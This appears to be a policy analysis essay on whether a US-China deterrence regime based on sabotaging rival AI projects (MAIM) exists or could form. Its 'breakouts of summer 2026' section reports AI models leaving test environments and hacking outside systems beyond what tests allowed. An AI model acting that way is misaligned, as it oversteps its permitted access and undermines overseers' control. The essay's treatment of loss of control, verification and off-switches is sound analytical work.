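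*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also models two states that either race or pause, but it reaches a different answer because it allows the harm from superintelligence to exceed the benefits of winning. Above certain levels of harm, a moratorium is in each state's own interest. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, likewise conclude that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. Neither result depends on a threat of attack. If two countries did pause for these reasons, an observer could easily attribute their restraint to MAIM when it came from fear of the technology.

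We can't use the models to determine which of these situations the United States and China are in, because the models' conclusions follow from the payoffs that the modellers chose. But they do help identify which facts matter, and the most important here seem to be whether one country's restraint makes everyone safer and whether either country expects its reputation to matter after the race.

### What players do in exercises

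In role-playing exercises, people make the choices that a model would otherwise calculate. *Intelligence Rising* is a game about developing advanced AI in which teams play technology companies and governments, such as those of China and the United States. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) summarises a paper by the game's developers on what they have seen players do.

The companies usually end up racing, and they often assure governments that they care about safety while giving it less priority internally. Cyber warfare is common, mostly for spying. Governments that believe they are falling behind sometimes use military force to prevent the leader from deploying a radically transformative AI. The developers say that this concern has grown over time.

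This is some evidence that intelligent people, put in a leader's position and told that AI will transform the world, will consider an attack and occasionally order one. But the players start with the belief that matters most, since they all know that transformative AI is possible and that the game is about it. Real leaders might take years to form that belief, or might never form it. Players also know that nobody will die if they get it wrong.

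An attack in such a game also suggests that deterrence failed in that round. The leading team either did not expect the attack or carried on regardless. In the MIRI author's tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese sides sabotaged each other and kept building, but more slowly. Both sets of exercises are closer to the middle row of the table above, where rivals are willing to attack and developers to take the risk, than to a standoff that keeps anyone from trying.

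## Do governments and companies behave as if a standoff exists?

Outsiders have to judge what real leaders believe from what those leaders say and do, because exercises can't show it. They need this evidence to judge whether two of the six conditions for a deterrence regime are met: common knowledge of the threat and actual restraint.

### Chinese warnings

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article on AI in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Chen's ministry runs much of China's espionage and counter-espionage, so it would probably help watch American AI projects. In the article's opening lines, reprinted in Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026), he calls AI the main battlefield of global technological competition.

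Chen then lists six risks, reported in 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026): threats to political security, stronger cyberattacks, espionage and leaks, foreign technological monopoly, disruption of social governance, and changes in warfare. Under cyberattacks, he names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. He thinks they mark a new stage in which AI finds software flaws on an industrial scale, and that this seriously endangers China's critical information infrastructure. Martin notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026) that Chen did not claim anyone had used either model against China.

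The head of Chinese intelligence therefore regards American AI as a security threat, which partly meets the first condition, that leaders believe the stakes are high. But he is worried about hacking with existing models. None of his six headings concerns a rival reaching superintelligence or an AI escaping its makers' control. According to Cowhig's 2026 translation of the first part of the article, he objects to American export controls and endorses a policy of self-reliance. In the published accounts, he neither threatens an American laboratory nor sets a limit that American research must not cross.

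A regulator's journal would be an odd place to threaten the United States, so the lack of a threat there proves little. But Chinese leaders do state red lines elsewhere. In Lima in November 2024, Xi Jinping told President Biden that China had four: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and system, and its right to development. The last could cover American chip controls, but it is hard to read as covering an American company's research.

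Xi warned President Trump about Taiwan but proposed cooperation on AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to the state news agency Xinhua's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi said the United States should keep doing the right thing on Taiwan and avoid major setbacks in relations. On AI, he said the two countries should communicate more about security risks and ensure that people always stay in control.

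In a July speech at Shanghai's World AI Conference, Xi had also called for timely measures against loss of control, according to Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026). Xinhua reports that he urged countries to oppose anyone who puts their own security above that of others, and connects this to technological barriers and the politicisation of scientific cooperation, which are standard Chinese complaints about export controls.

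Chinese commentators outside the government have taken American progress seriously too. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" in June. He proposed a Chinese system for attack and defence, which Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a "Chinese Mythos"* (2026) notes was his own company's product. Li (2026), in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, expected Mythos to intensify geopolitical competition. Li works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank close to Chen's ministry.

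Others think China is doing well in AI. Asia Times (2026) reports that state media and commentators argued that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining an advantage. This may be propaganda, but a government that believed it would have little reason to risk a war over an American laboratory.

China is not known to have threatened to disable an American AI project, or to have set a red line on superintelligence or automated AI research. It could have done either in private or in less accessible military writings. Chinese military theorists have long written about "systems destruction warfare", the paralysing of the networks and command systems an enemy needs to fight. Data centres would be natural targets in such a war. But this is a theory of how to win a war that has already started, so a laboratory could not learn from it what research would provoke an attack in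 peacetime.

### American statements

The Trump administration's language suggests that it doesn't expect a bid for AI dominance to get its data centres sabotaged. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, sets the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" and proposes to reach it with faster construction, more exports and tighter chip controls. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in government science, and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's.

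Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary and Trump's main negotiator with China on AI, takes a similar line. After the Shenzhen meeting he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His view conflicts with MAIM, under which a large lead puts a country in danger.

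None of these statements threatens an attack if a Chinese laboratory does a particular kind of research. But they are political documents and remarks meant for the public, and the Pentagon's classified plans may differ.

The two governments do show some fear of tampering. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied building in any back door. The American Action Plan recommends keeping equipment from China and other adversaries out of the power and telecommunications systems that AI development relies on.

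This may be the best public evidence that each side thinks the other could disable its AI. Both responded by trying to make their systems harder to attack, as rivals do in a sabotage contest. Even the Chinese response has another explanation, because China would have reason to develop its own chips whether or not it trusted Nvidia. Bessent said in November 2026 that this effort was why Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's more powerful H200 chips.

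On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also accused Chinese developers of copying the abilities of American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that Beijing called the accusation unfounded. If the accusation is true, Chinese companies were benefiting from American models and would lose that benefit if someone disabled the models.

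### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China began 2026 with no official dialogue on AI under Trump. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, they agreed to start one. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* calls the promise of the new channels uncertain. The first talks took place in September, shortly before Xi visited Washington.

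At the Washington summit, the leaders agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for serious incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

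CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. Such communications could help keep an accident from turning into a war, but they would be just as useful if neither side had ever thought of sabotaging an AI project.

Before the November meeting, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

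After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xinhua's account omits this agreement but includes Xi's more general remark about human control. In 2024, Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement limits how militaries use AI but does not restrict AI research. It would also permit sabotage if a person ordered it.

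Terminology makes the talks harder to interpret. The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, although Xinhua still reports Xi using the term "artificial intelligence". Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen without going into a specific definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A headline about a superintelligence dialogue is therefore weak evidence that the leaders discussed AI vastly better than humans. The term also can't define a red line if it covers every chatbot.

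The rivalry continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, at a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders that Xi also attended. The two were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

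These talks could eventually lead to some of the shared understanding that deterrence requires. So far the two sides have described AI as both a common danger and an area of competition. Published accounts of the three summits contain no sign that either side warned the other to stop a project.

### The breakouts of summer 2026

If rivals won't tolerate a project that might lose control of its AI, they had a chance to object in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI admitted that some of its models had left a test environment without human direction and hacked into the working systems of Hugging Face, another American AI company. Anthropic then found that its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and by September it had counted four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In August Meta confirmed a similar case.

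The British government's AI Security Institute tested seven models and recorded 19 actions that clearly went beyond what the tests allowed, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards, and it found no evidence of harm in the real world. Britain is an American ally, but it could suffer from a loss of control over AI as much as any of America's rivals, and in this case it responded by doing research and publishing the results.

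Xinhua, China's official news agency, was more sceptical. Its article *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026) quotes an academic at Imperial College London who thought OpenAI's warning about its unreleased model conveniently advertised it. An Oxford researcher told the agency that people had intentionally turned off the guardrails in the breakout he discussed, so it was not a case of AI "going rogue". The article concludes that the incidents strengthen the case for global safety rules.

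The Cyberspace Administration did treat the underlying risk as real. The day after Chen's article appeared, it published a new version of its AI governance framework, which focuses on autonomous agents and lists loss of control as a core risk. Martin notes that the framework is guidance, not law. It addresses Chinese developers, whose models could also escape.

Trump and Xi had agreed to hold AI talks in May, before OpenAI's admission, so the incident channel does not appear to be a direct response to the breakouts, though they may have made it more urgent.

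No foreign government is publicly known to have threatened OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta over these incidents, or demanded that they stop. This is only weak evidence against MAIM, because the models did little lasting damage, the best-known victim was American, and the companies reported the incidents themselves. Hendrycks and Khoja expect sabotage only against projects that look like an imminent threat to a rival's survival, and the Hugging Face intrusion clearly did not look like one.

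Still, the incidents gave any government that intended to act against a worse case an unusually good opportunity to say what it would not accept. Beijing instead asked for rules, and its news agency suggested that the Americans were exaggerating. Such disbelief is a problem for deterrence, because a government that dismisses a loss of control as marketing will not threaten anyone over it.

### What developers plan and build

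OpenAI has publicly set a date for something close to an intelligence recursion. In October 2025 Sam Altman said the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added that OpenAI might fail completely, but that the public ought to know about the goal because its possible effects were so great. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI might be only one or two years from building its successors on its own.

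Chinese companies have announced similar ambitions. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a path to artificial superintelligence that would end with AI improving itself and surpassing humans. At the time, Alibaba was spending at least 380 billion yuan (more than $50 billion) over three years on AI and cloud computing.

These announcements may be partly aimed at investors. But fully automated research is the red line Hendrycks and Khoja propose, and a company that expected a foreign state to sabotage it for crossing that line would be unwise to publish the date it plans to do so. The most likely explanation is that no government has told these companies the line exists.

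Where and how companies build data centres also suggests that they worry more about speed than about missiles. OpenAI has published the counties where it and its partners are building, including several in Texas. In 2025 Meta began putting some of its AI chips in large tents because they were quicker to put up than ordinary buildings, though tents offer very little protection against drones. China has for years encouraged companies to build data centres in its western and northern regions, where land and electricity are cheap. This puts the data centres farther from the coast, but the government's stated reasons are economic.

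A few sites are well protected, but this does not prove that their owners fear sabotage of their research. Companies and governments had reasons to protect important data before they had frontier AI projects. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, opened a data centre in tunnels inside a Guizhou hill in 2018, long before anyone proposed MAIM.

The Emirates began revising their plans for the Abu Dhabi campus within months of Iran's strikes, so fear of attack can evidently quickly change how people build. American developers have made no comparable public change at home, which suggests they don't expect missile strikes there.

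Secrecy is increasing, but mostly to prevent theft. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted staff access to sensitive work and strengthened physical security at its data centres, and that this clampdown had sped up after DeepSeek's success. When Anthropic introduced stricter protection for its models in May 2025, its policy aimed to protect against most criminals and hacktivists, but not against states that targeted the company specifically. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear that they might reveal secrets or be detained. Stronger physical security and closer checks on staff would also hinder a saboteur, so outsiders can't always tell whether a company is guarding against theft or sabotage.

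In November, Anthropic decided to delay training its next frontier model to do alignment and security work. This is the clearest recent case of a leading developer holding back, but no reporting on the decision mentions a foreign threat to disable the training. Anthropic may well fear that a foreign state would steal the model, but a state planning to steal it would want the training to succeed.

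### The calls to slow down

In September 2026 people inside the industry called publicly for slower development because they feared the technology. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, although he judged current models low-risk.

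Competition came up mainly as an obstacle. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety together. Chatbot subscribers then sued four companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press story *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). In these accounts, the companies worry about AI, their competitors and the courts, but not about Chinese sabotage.

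China's reaction is also hard to reconcile with a standoff. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that Beijing dismissed American calls to slow down while warning that AI threatened China's stability. If Chinese leaders expected to lose the race and were prepared to use sabotage to stop it, they should have welcomed an American slowdown, at least in private. They may have rejected the calls because they suspected a trick to keep China behind, or because they want AI for its economic benefits.

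### How could anyone tell?

Deterrence is hard to observe when it works, because nothing happens. A defender of MAIM can accept everything above and reply that governments may have made their threats in secret, or that no project may yet have come close enough to the line for anyone to need a threat.

Governments can make threats in secret. The apparent Chinese warning at the Geneva meeting of December 2024 leaked within four months, in April 2025, but nobody knows how many other warnings may have stayed secret.

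Public silence about secret threats should only slightly lower the estimated chance that they exist, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that secret threats are already restraining a leading AI project at 30 per cent. If they are, there is a 70 per cent chance that the public has heard nothing about them. If they aren't, the chance of silence is 95 per cent. Hearing nothing should then lower the estimate from 30 to 24 per cent.

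Developers' actions, such as openly planning to automate research, should generally change the estimate more than governments' silence does. If developers would announce such plans only 20 per cent of the time when threats were restraining them, and 80 per cent of the time otherwise, the estimate falls to about 7 per cent. Different assumptions would give a different figure.

This calculation does not apply to the second explanation. If the line lies well ahead, developers could announce their plans, build in tents and continue at full speed until they reached it. Only general deterrence would be operating today. This explanation fits the evidence better than secret threats do.

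General deterrence usually leaves visible evidence. The United States publicly promised to defend Western Europe and kept troops there to show it was serious. Even Freedman's "existential deterrence", which needs no explicit threat, worked on leaders who had seen what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Nobody has publicly shown that a state can stop a frontier AI project, so leaders have less reason to be cautious.

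The explanations lead to different expectations about what will happen as research becomes more automated.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Secret threats already restrain someone | A project stops or changes course without a technical or commercial reason, and leaks or archives later reveal a foreign warning |
| The line lies ahead | Warnings become more specific as a project approaches recursion, and the developer turns back before crossing |
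| Developers fear the technology | Pauses follow bad safety results, whether or not a rival is able to attack |
| Nobody is deterred | A developer starts a recursion openly, and its government supports it or does nothing |

The timing of restraint would help distinguish fear of sabotage from fear of the technology itself. If developers are holding back because of sabotage, they should become more careful after a rival demonstrates a new way to attack data centres, and less careful once their defences improve. If they are holding back because of safety, they should become more careful after their models behave badly, and better air defences should make no difference. Anthropic's delay looks more like the second case, though its concern about theft means safety was not the only reason.

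How much a developer reveals about its work could also indicate whether it fears sabotage. A developer that fears only theft should keep its methods secret, but if it fears being sabotaged for crossing a line, it has a reason to show its rival that it hasn't crossed it. Perhaps it would admit inspectors or publish how much of its research people still direct. Pachocki's publication of OpenAI's pretraining losses is a small step in this direction, though his stated aim was shared safety limits.

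OpenAI's timetable gives an approximate date for the test. If the company has a true automated researcher by March 2028 and uses it to design new models without human direction, it will have crossed the line that Hendrycks and Khoja suggest. If no government then threatens OpenAI, it will be much harder to argue that governments had held back only because the line had not yet been reached. If OpenAI survived an attack and carried on regardless, that would suggest a sabotage contest. The best evidence for deterrence would be a decision to keep people in charge of the research, along with documents or testimony showing that fear of a foreign attack was one of the reasons.

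## What would have to change for the regime to exist?

One government could supply some of what a deterrence regime still lacks, but the rest would require two to act together. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish forms of MAIM along similar lines. In the minimal form, each state relies on its own spies, hackers and warnings, without a treaty. A more stable form adds verification and enforcement. They think the minimal form could develop into the more stable one, because fear of sabotage would give governments a strong reason to admit inspectors, which they would otherwise be slow to do.

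*Superintelligence Strategy*, the original paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, recommends both unilateral and cooperative measures. A state could, on its own, prepare better cyberattacks, build its data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people, and tell a rival how it would escalate. Other measures require the rival's cooperation: inspections, joint off-switches that would let more than one state halt a project, and an understanding that neither side will harden its projects against attack.

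In the critique of MAIM that MIRI published in April 2025, David Abecassis set out seven conditions for deterrence to work. Three concern the red line. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing it, and rivals must be able to monitor it and communicate it clearly. Two concern the threat, which rivals must have the credible means and will to carry out. The last two concern the state being deterred, which must expect to lose more than it gains by crossing the line and must respond to incentives. Abecassis considers the red line MAIM's main weakness and would fix it first.

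### A red line that both sides can recognise

Hendrycks and Khoja would set the red line at an intelligence recursion. Abecassis objects that this is the last point at which anyone could react. A fleet of AI systems that writes ordinary software differs little from one that builds a cyberweapon able to disable a nuclear arsenal, so rivals would have to watch more closely and respond faster than seems practical.

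A developer could also approach the line by "salami slicing", taking steps too small to justify an attack. Suppose people do half of a laboratory's research, and each new model halves their share, to 25 per cent, then about 12, 6 and 3. A government that tolerated 6 per cent would struggle to explain attacking at 3 per cent. The share never reaches zero, so the laboratory would never cross a line drawn at full autonomy, even after its staff had stopped making much difference to the results.

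Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that make a recursion possible, would catch much ordinary progress, because a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too. Developers also can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at a particular task. They can improve a model considerably after its main training, so one that passed an inspection might cross the line later.

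Abecassis would therefore put the line at things outsiders can count, such as factories for advanced chips or large concentrations of computing power. Monitoring and denial would then become practical, but the aim would change from steering advanced AI to preventing it, which would also delay its benefits. A limit on the computing used in each training run would not account for a developer's gains from better methods and data. A limit on the chips at one site would also restrict experiments and the later stages of training, but a site of the permitted size could still do steadily more as methods improved.

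Hendrycks and Khoja deny that a line has to be precise. Besides the American power grid, they cite the law, where deliberately vague words such as "reasonable" still constrain people. Tax law, which avoids such words, is particularly fragile, they say. They accept that vagueness has limits, since a rival would learn very little from a threat tied to "AGI". They would start with a somewhat ambiguous line and clarify it through continuing talks.

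The comparison with law is weak because a judge can settle a dispute between two people about what is reasonable, but states have no judge they must both obey. A state might first learn where a vague AI threshold lies when a rival launches a cyberattack against it. Vague threats also work best when the threatened party gives up little by staying well clear of the threshold. A government gives up almost nothing by leaving a rival's power grid alone, but an AI company that stayed well clear of automated research would give up a tool that is already speeding up its work.

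Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that deterrence can work with some vagueness, but a line against recursion should not be vague. A more recognisable line might forbid a specific practice, such as letting an AI system start training its successor without a named person's approval. A developer could satisfy that rule by approving every request without review, so the rule would achieve little without inspectors.

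Either government could announce a red line tomorrow, but it would deter only if the other side's developers could recognise it. Neither is publicly known to have done so. International campaigners have concentrated on other dangers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists six subjects on which workshops for the Global Call for AI Red Lines converged: mass manipulation, children's safety, loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and lethal autonomous weapons. Automated AI research would at best fall under loss of control. The debate also focuses largely on making developers show that a model lacks dangerous abilities before they sell it, but a recursion could run entirely on models that are not for sale.

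### Enough sight of rival projects

Governments can improve their own spying, and developers can publish more about their work. Anything further requires a rival to let inspectors in. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand this. Abecassis finds the argument circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't see, and it would need the inspectors to see them. He thinks the way out would be to threaten something else, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, until the rival agreed to inspections. He says this seems unprecedented and expects states to resist such blackmail.

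The circularity may be less strict than he suggests. A state could start with what satellites and spies already show, obtain modest access, and use that to justify asking for more. Somewhat similarly, the superpowers relied on their own satellites to check the arms agreements of 1972, and accepted regular inspections on each other's soil only in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. But that took fifteen years, which is a long time in AI development.

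Countries can also end access they once granted. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* offers the Treaty on Open Skies as a model because it let countries fly reconnaissance aircraft over one another's territory. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021.

Inspectors would have to look inside the computers, because aerial photographs would not reveal a recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using an AI inspector, which would examine a project's code and commands on site and report only whether the project was keeping to its declared limits, so the developer would not have to show its secrets to foreigners. Both governments would have to trust the inspector and the chips it ran on, and they would still need some way to find undeclared sites. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls a universally trusted computing system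 for weapons verification "an unprecedented technical and diplomatic challenge". Hendrycks and Khoja are more hopeful and describe verification research since March 2025 as early but promising.

The closest thing to such an inspection so far is METR's eleven-week stay at Anthropic in 2026, but METR is an American organisation and had the company's consent. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in September Dario Amodei called for laboratories and countries to cooperate in pacing AI development, with more outside observers. No American or Chinese developer is publicly known to have admitted inspectors from the other country.

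### Ways to disable a project without starting a war

Each state can prepare its own sabotage, much of it in secret, but it is hard to find methods that stop a project for long enough, keep working after the victim has seen them, and do not provoke a war. Abecassis doubts that hacking would stop a project for long enough. He says Stuxnet affected only about 11 per cent of vulnerable centrifuges. AI chips differ in design and belong to different companies, so malicious software might spread unevenly, and engineers who noticed it could turn off the power.

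States could also make sabotage easier on purpose. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks what an acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would look like. One possibility is a joint off-switch. For instance, chips could be designed to run only with regularly renewed permission from both governments, so either could stop them by withholding it.

A reliable remote shutdown switch would disable an AI project more quickly and safely than a missile. But a government that held the switch could also use it for other purposes, perhaps to cripple a rival's computing during a crisis over Taiwan. China summoned Nvidia in 2025 merely on suspicion that its H20 chips could be shut down remotely, so agreement on a switch seems distant. Neither the United States nor China has announced plans for one.

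Weaker sabotage might be enough if a rival needed longer to break out. The MIRI agenda suggests that countries could dismantle data centres and chip factories, much as navies scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. This might not work once AI systems could automate research, because a country might then break out quickly with few chips. Countries might also have to delete their best systems and go back to weaker ones. The agenda says that verifying this would be difficult, and a secret copy of a model, which can fit on one disk, would be much easier to hide than a warship.

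### Warnings that the other side believes

A government that makes a threat needs an office responsible for it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States has made no clear commitments about protecting private companies' AI assets or about the consequences of attacking them. No American office is responsible for extending existing deterrence policy to AI. The paper recommends a detailed, mostly classified framework for officials and a short public statement that is deliberately less specific.

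MAIM would require the United States to set out which foreign AI research it would sabotage and what a rival could do to avoid it. A classified policy of this kind may exist. But the United States has no declared policy for the more familiar task of deterring rivals from stealing or sabotaging American companies' AI, which suggests that officials have not got very far.

Beijing could also supply its half on its own, and a private message would be enough if the right people received it. But the warning would have to reach a company as well as a government. If China told the White House that it would not tolerate a recursion at OpenAI, American officials would have to take the threat seriously, pass it on to the company, and have a legal way to restrain it. They would also need to believe that China would leave OpenAI alone if it complied.

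### Limits on hardening

Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the idea of an international ban on putting data centres in bunkers or on submarines. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a precedent for states agreeing to remain vulnerable to attack. A state that accepted such a limit alone would invite attack, so at least two states would have to accept it together.

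Banning bunkers is sensible because satellites can often see the digging, but the ban would preserve a dangerous kind of vulnerability. Data centres would stay open to missiles and drones, while their networks would be no easier to hack. Governments are unlikely to promise to keep those networks weak, because strong defences also stop criminals and terrorists from stealing the models. If computer security kept improving while the ban held, the standoff would depend more and more on air strikes.

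In 2026 most of the pressure was to protect AI better. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, urged the president to designate AI a critical infrastructure sector, partly because of threats such as data poisoning and supply-chain tampering. The United Arab Emirates was redesigning its AI campus to survive attacks, and Anthropic had delayed a training run in part to improve its security.

Building data centres in remote places has gone further, though mostly because land and power are cheap there. West Texas and Inner Mongolia have large sites, but the biggest, Colossus 2, is in Memphis, a city of about 600,000 people.

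### A channel for a crisis

The September 2026 agreement on a channel for AI incidents is the most visible progress on any of these conditions, although neither government has published its procedures. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written when no such channel existed, explains that the existing hotlines fell short in speed, technical expertise, protocols and resilience. The emergencies it considers include a malfunctioning AI system, stolen models spreading uncontrollably, and a compromised system attacking infrastructure in several countries.

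Under MAIM, the two governments would find it hardest to talk after a ruined training run or a substation fire, when one wanted to know whether the other was responsible and what it would do next. A state that had attacked secretly would have reason to lie, while one that meant the attack as a warning would have to admit it. The other side might also refuse to talk. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

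People still disagree about what the US-China dialogue is for. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the former Biden administration official Chris McGuire wants agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. The industry analyst Paul Triolo doesn't expect arms control, but thinks the talks could create a crisis-management mechanism in which the two governments define red lines. Such a mechanism would supply two of the conditions MAIM lacks, even if neither government wanted a standoff based on sabotage.

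### The case for reducing vulnerability

Other strategists would rather make attacks on AI pointless. Under RAND's Rideout strategy, by Frelinger and Mueller, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter its adversaries' AI-enabled weapons. A rival would then gain less by attacking, and Americans would have less reason to panic if a rival pulled ahead. The strategy is meant neither to win the race to AGI nor to slow it.

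Under Mazarr's proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress. The United States would also improve its intelligence and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Most importantly, it would protect its AI industry by hiding, dispersing, defending and hardening sites and by adding spare capacity. It would keep the means to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect to go unpunished. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and sees no obvious threshold at which a state should attack. He worries more about dangers such as a terrorist using AI to make a pathogen, which bombing a rival's data centres would not prevent.

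If these programmes succeeded, MAIM could not form. In the earlier example, a developer that would spend 10 to win 100 held back only if an attack was more than 90 per cent likely to stop its project. If dispersal reduced that chance to 50 per cent, the developer would go ahead, but its rival would still find an attack worthwhile. The rival would leave the project alone only if the chance fell below 20 per cent. Resilience could therefore produce the stability Mazarr wants if the programme were thorough, but a half-finished programme could produce a sabotage contest.

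A state can do most of this by itself, and AI companies already have commercial reasons to want better security. These are considerable advantages over MAIM. But hardening an industry takes years, and a rival might attack while it still could. Better protection would also make it harder for outsiders to stop a project whose developer had lost control. Mazarr relies on better alignment and control of AI to address that danger.

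*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a related proposal that reverses MAIM's threat. Baum and colleagues suggested in 2022 that states could threaten to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure. Rival AI powers might then coexist fairly peacefully because the threat of retaliation would deter sabotage.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, focus on the fear that might provoke an attack, and ask how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. It could, for example, make public promises or write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern how its models behave. Such promises are hard to believe because overwhelming power could make the reward for breaking them larger than any penalty, and because leaders and their aims change.

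Partial reassurance can be enough, however. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50 per cent chance that AI can give a country a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and a 40 per cent chance that it would then destroy the Chinese state. Multiplying these puts the danger to the Chinese state at 10 per cent. If American restraint halved the 40 per cent figure, the danger would fall to 5 per cent. In the earlier example, covert sabotage was worthwhile only above about 7 per cent, so this reduction would be enough to prevent it.

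| Proposal | What would prevent a disaster | Vulnerability to sabotage | Could one state begin alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal MAIM | Fear of sabotage | Kept | Yes |
| MAIM with verification | Fear of sabotage, with inspections to spare harmless projects | Kept by agreement | No |
| Abecassis's earlier red lines | Threats against chip factories or large concentrations of computing | Kept | Yes, though rivals would resist |
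| Rideout and Resilient Equilibrium | Attacks that would achieve too little to be worthwhile | Reduced | Mostly |
| Patell and Guest's restraint | Less fear of what the leader would do | Unchanged | Yes, but rivals have to believe it |

### Would an inspected regime still be MAIM?

The stable form of MAIM, with inspectors, off-switches and a ban on bunkers, would look much like an arms control treaty. The MIRI agenda describes a "Threat of Sabotage" scenario in which AI advances slowly because countries threaten to interfere with one another's projects. It says that if those countries added monitoring and reduced their AI infrastructure, the result would resemble an Off Switch, its term for an internationally agreed ability to halt dangerous AI work.

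MIRI hopes countries would move from the standoff to the Off Switch, because even countries that no longer feared their rivals might rush to build superintelligence for profit and lose control of it. It rates the risk of war as high under the standoff and low under the Off Switch, but these are its own judgements, and it advocates the Off Switch. The Off Switch could also be dangerous if a government refused to join or was caught cheating.

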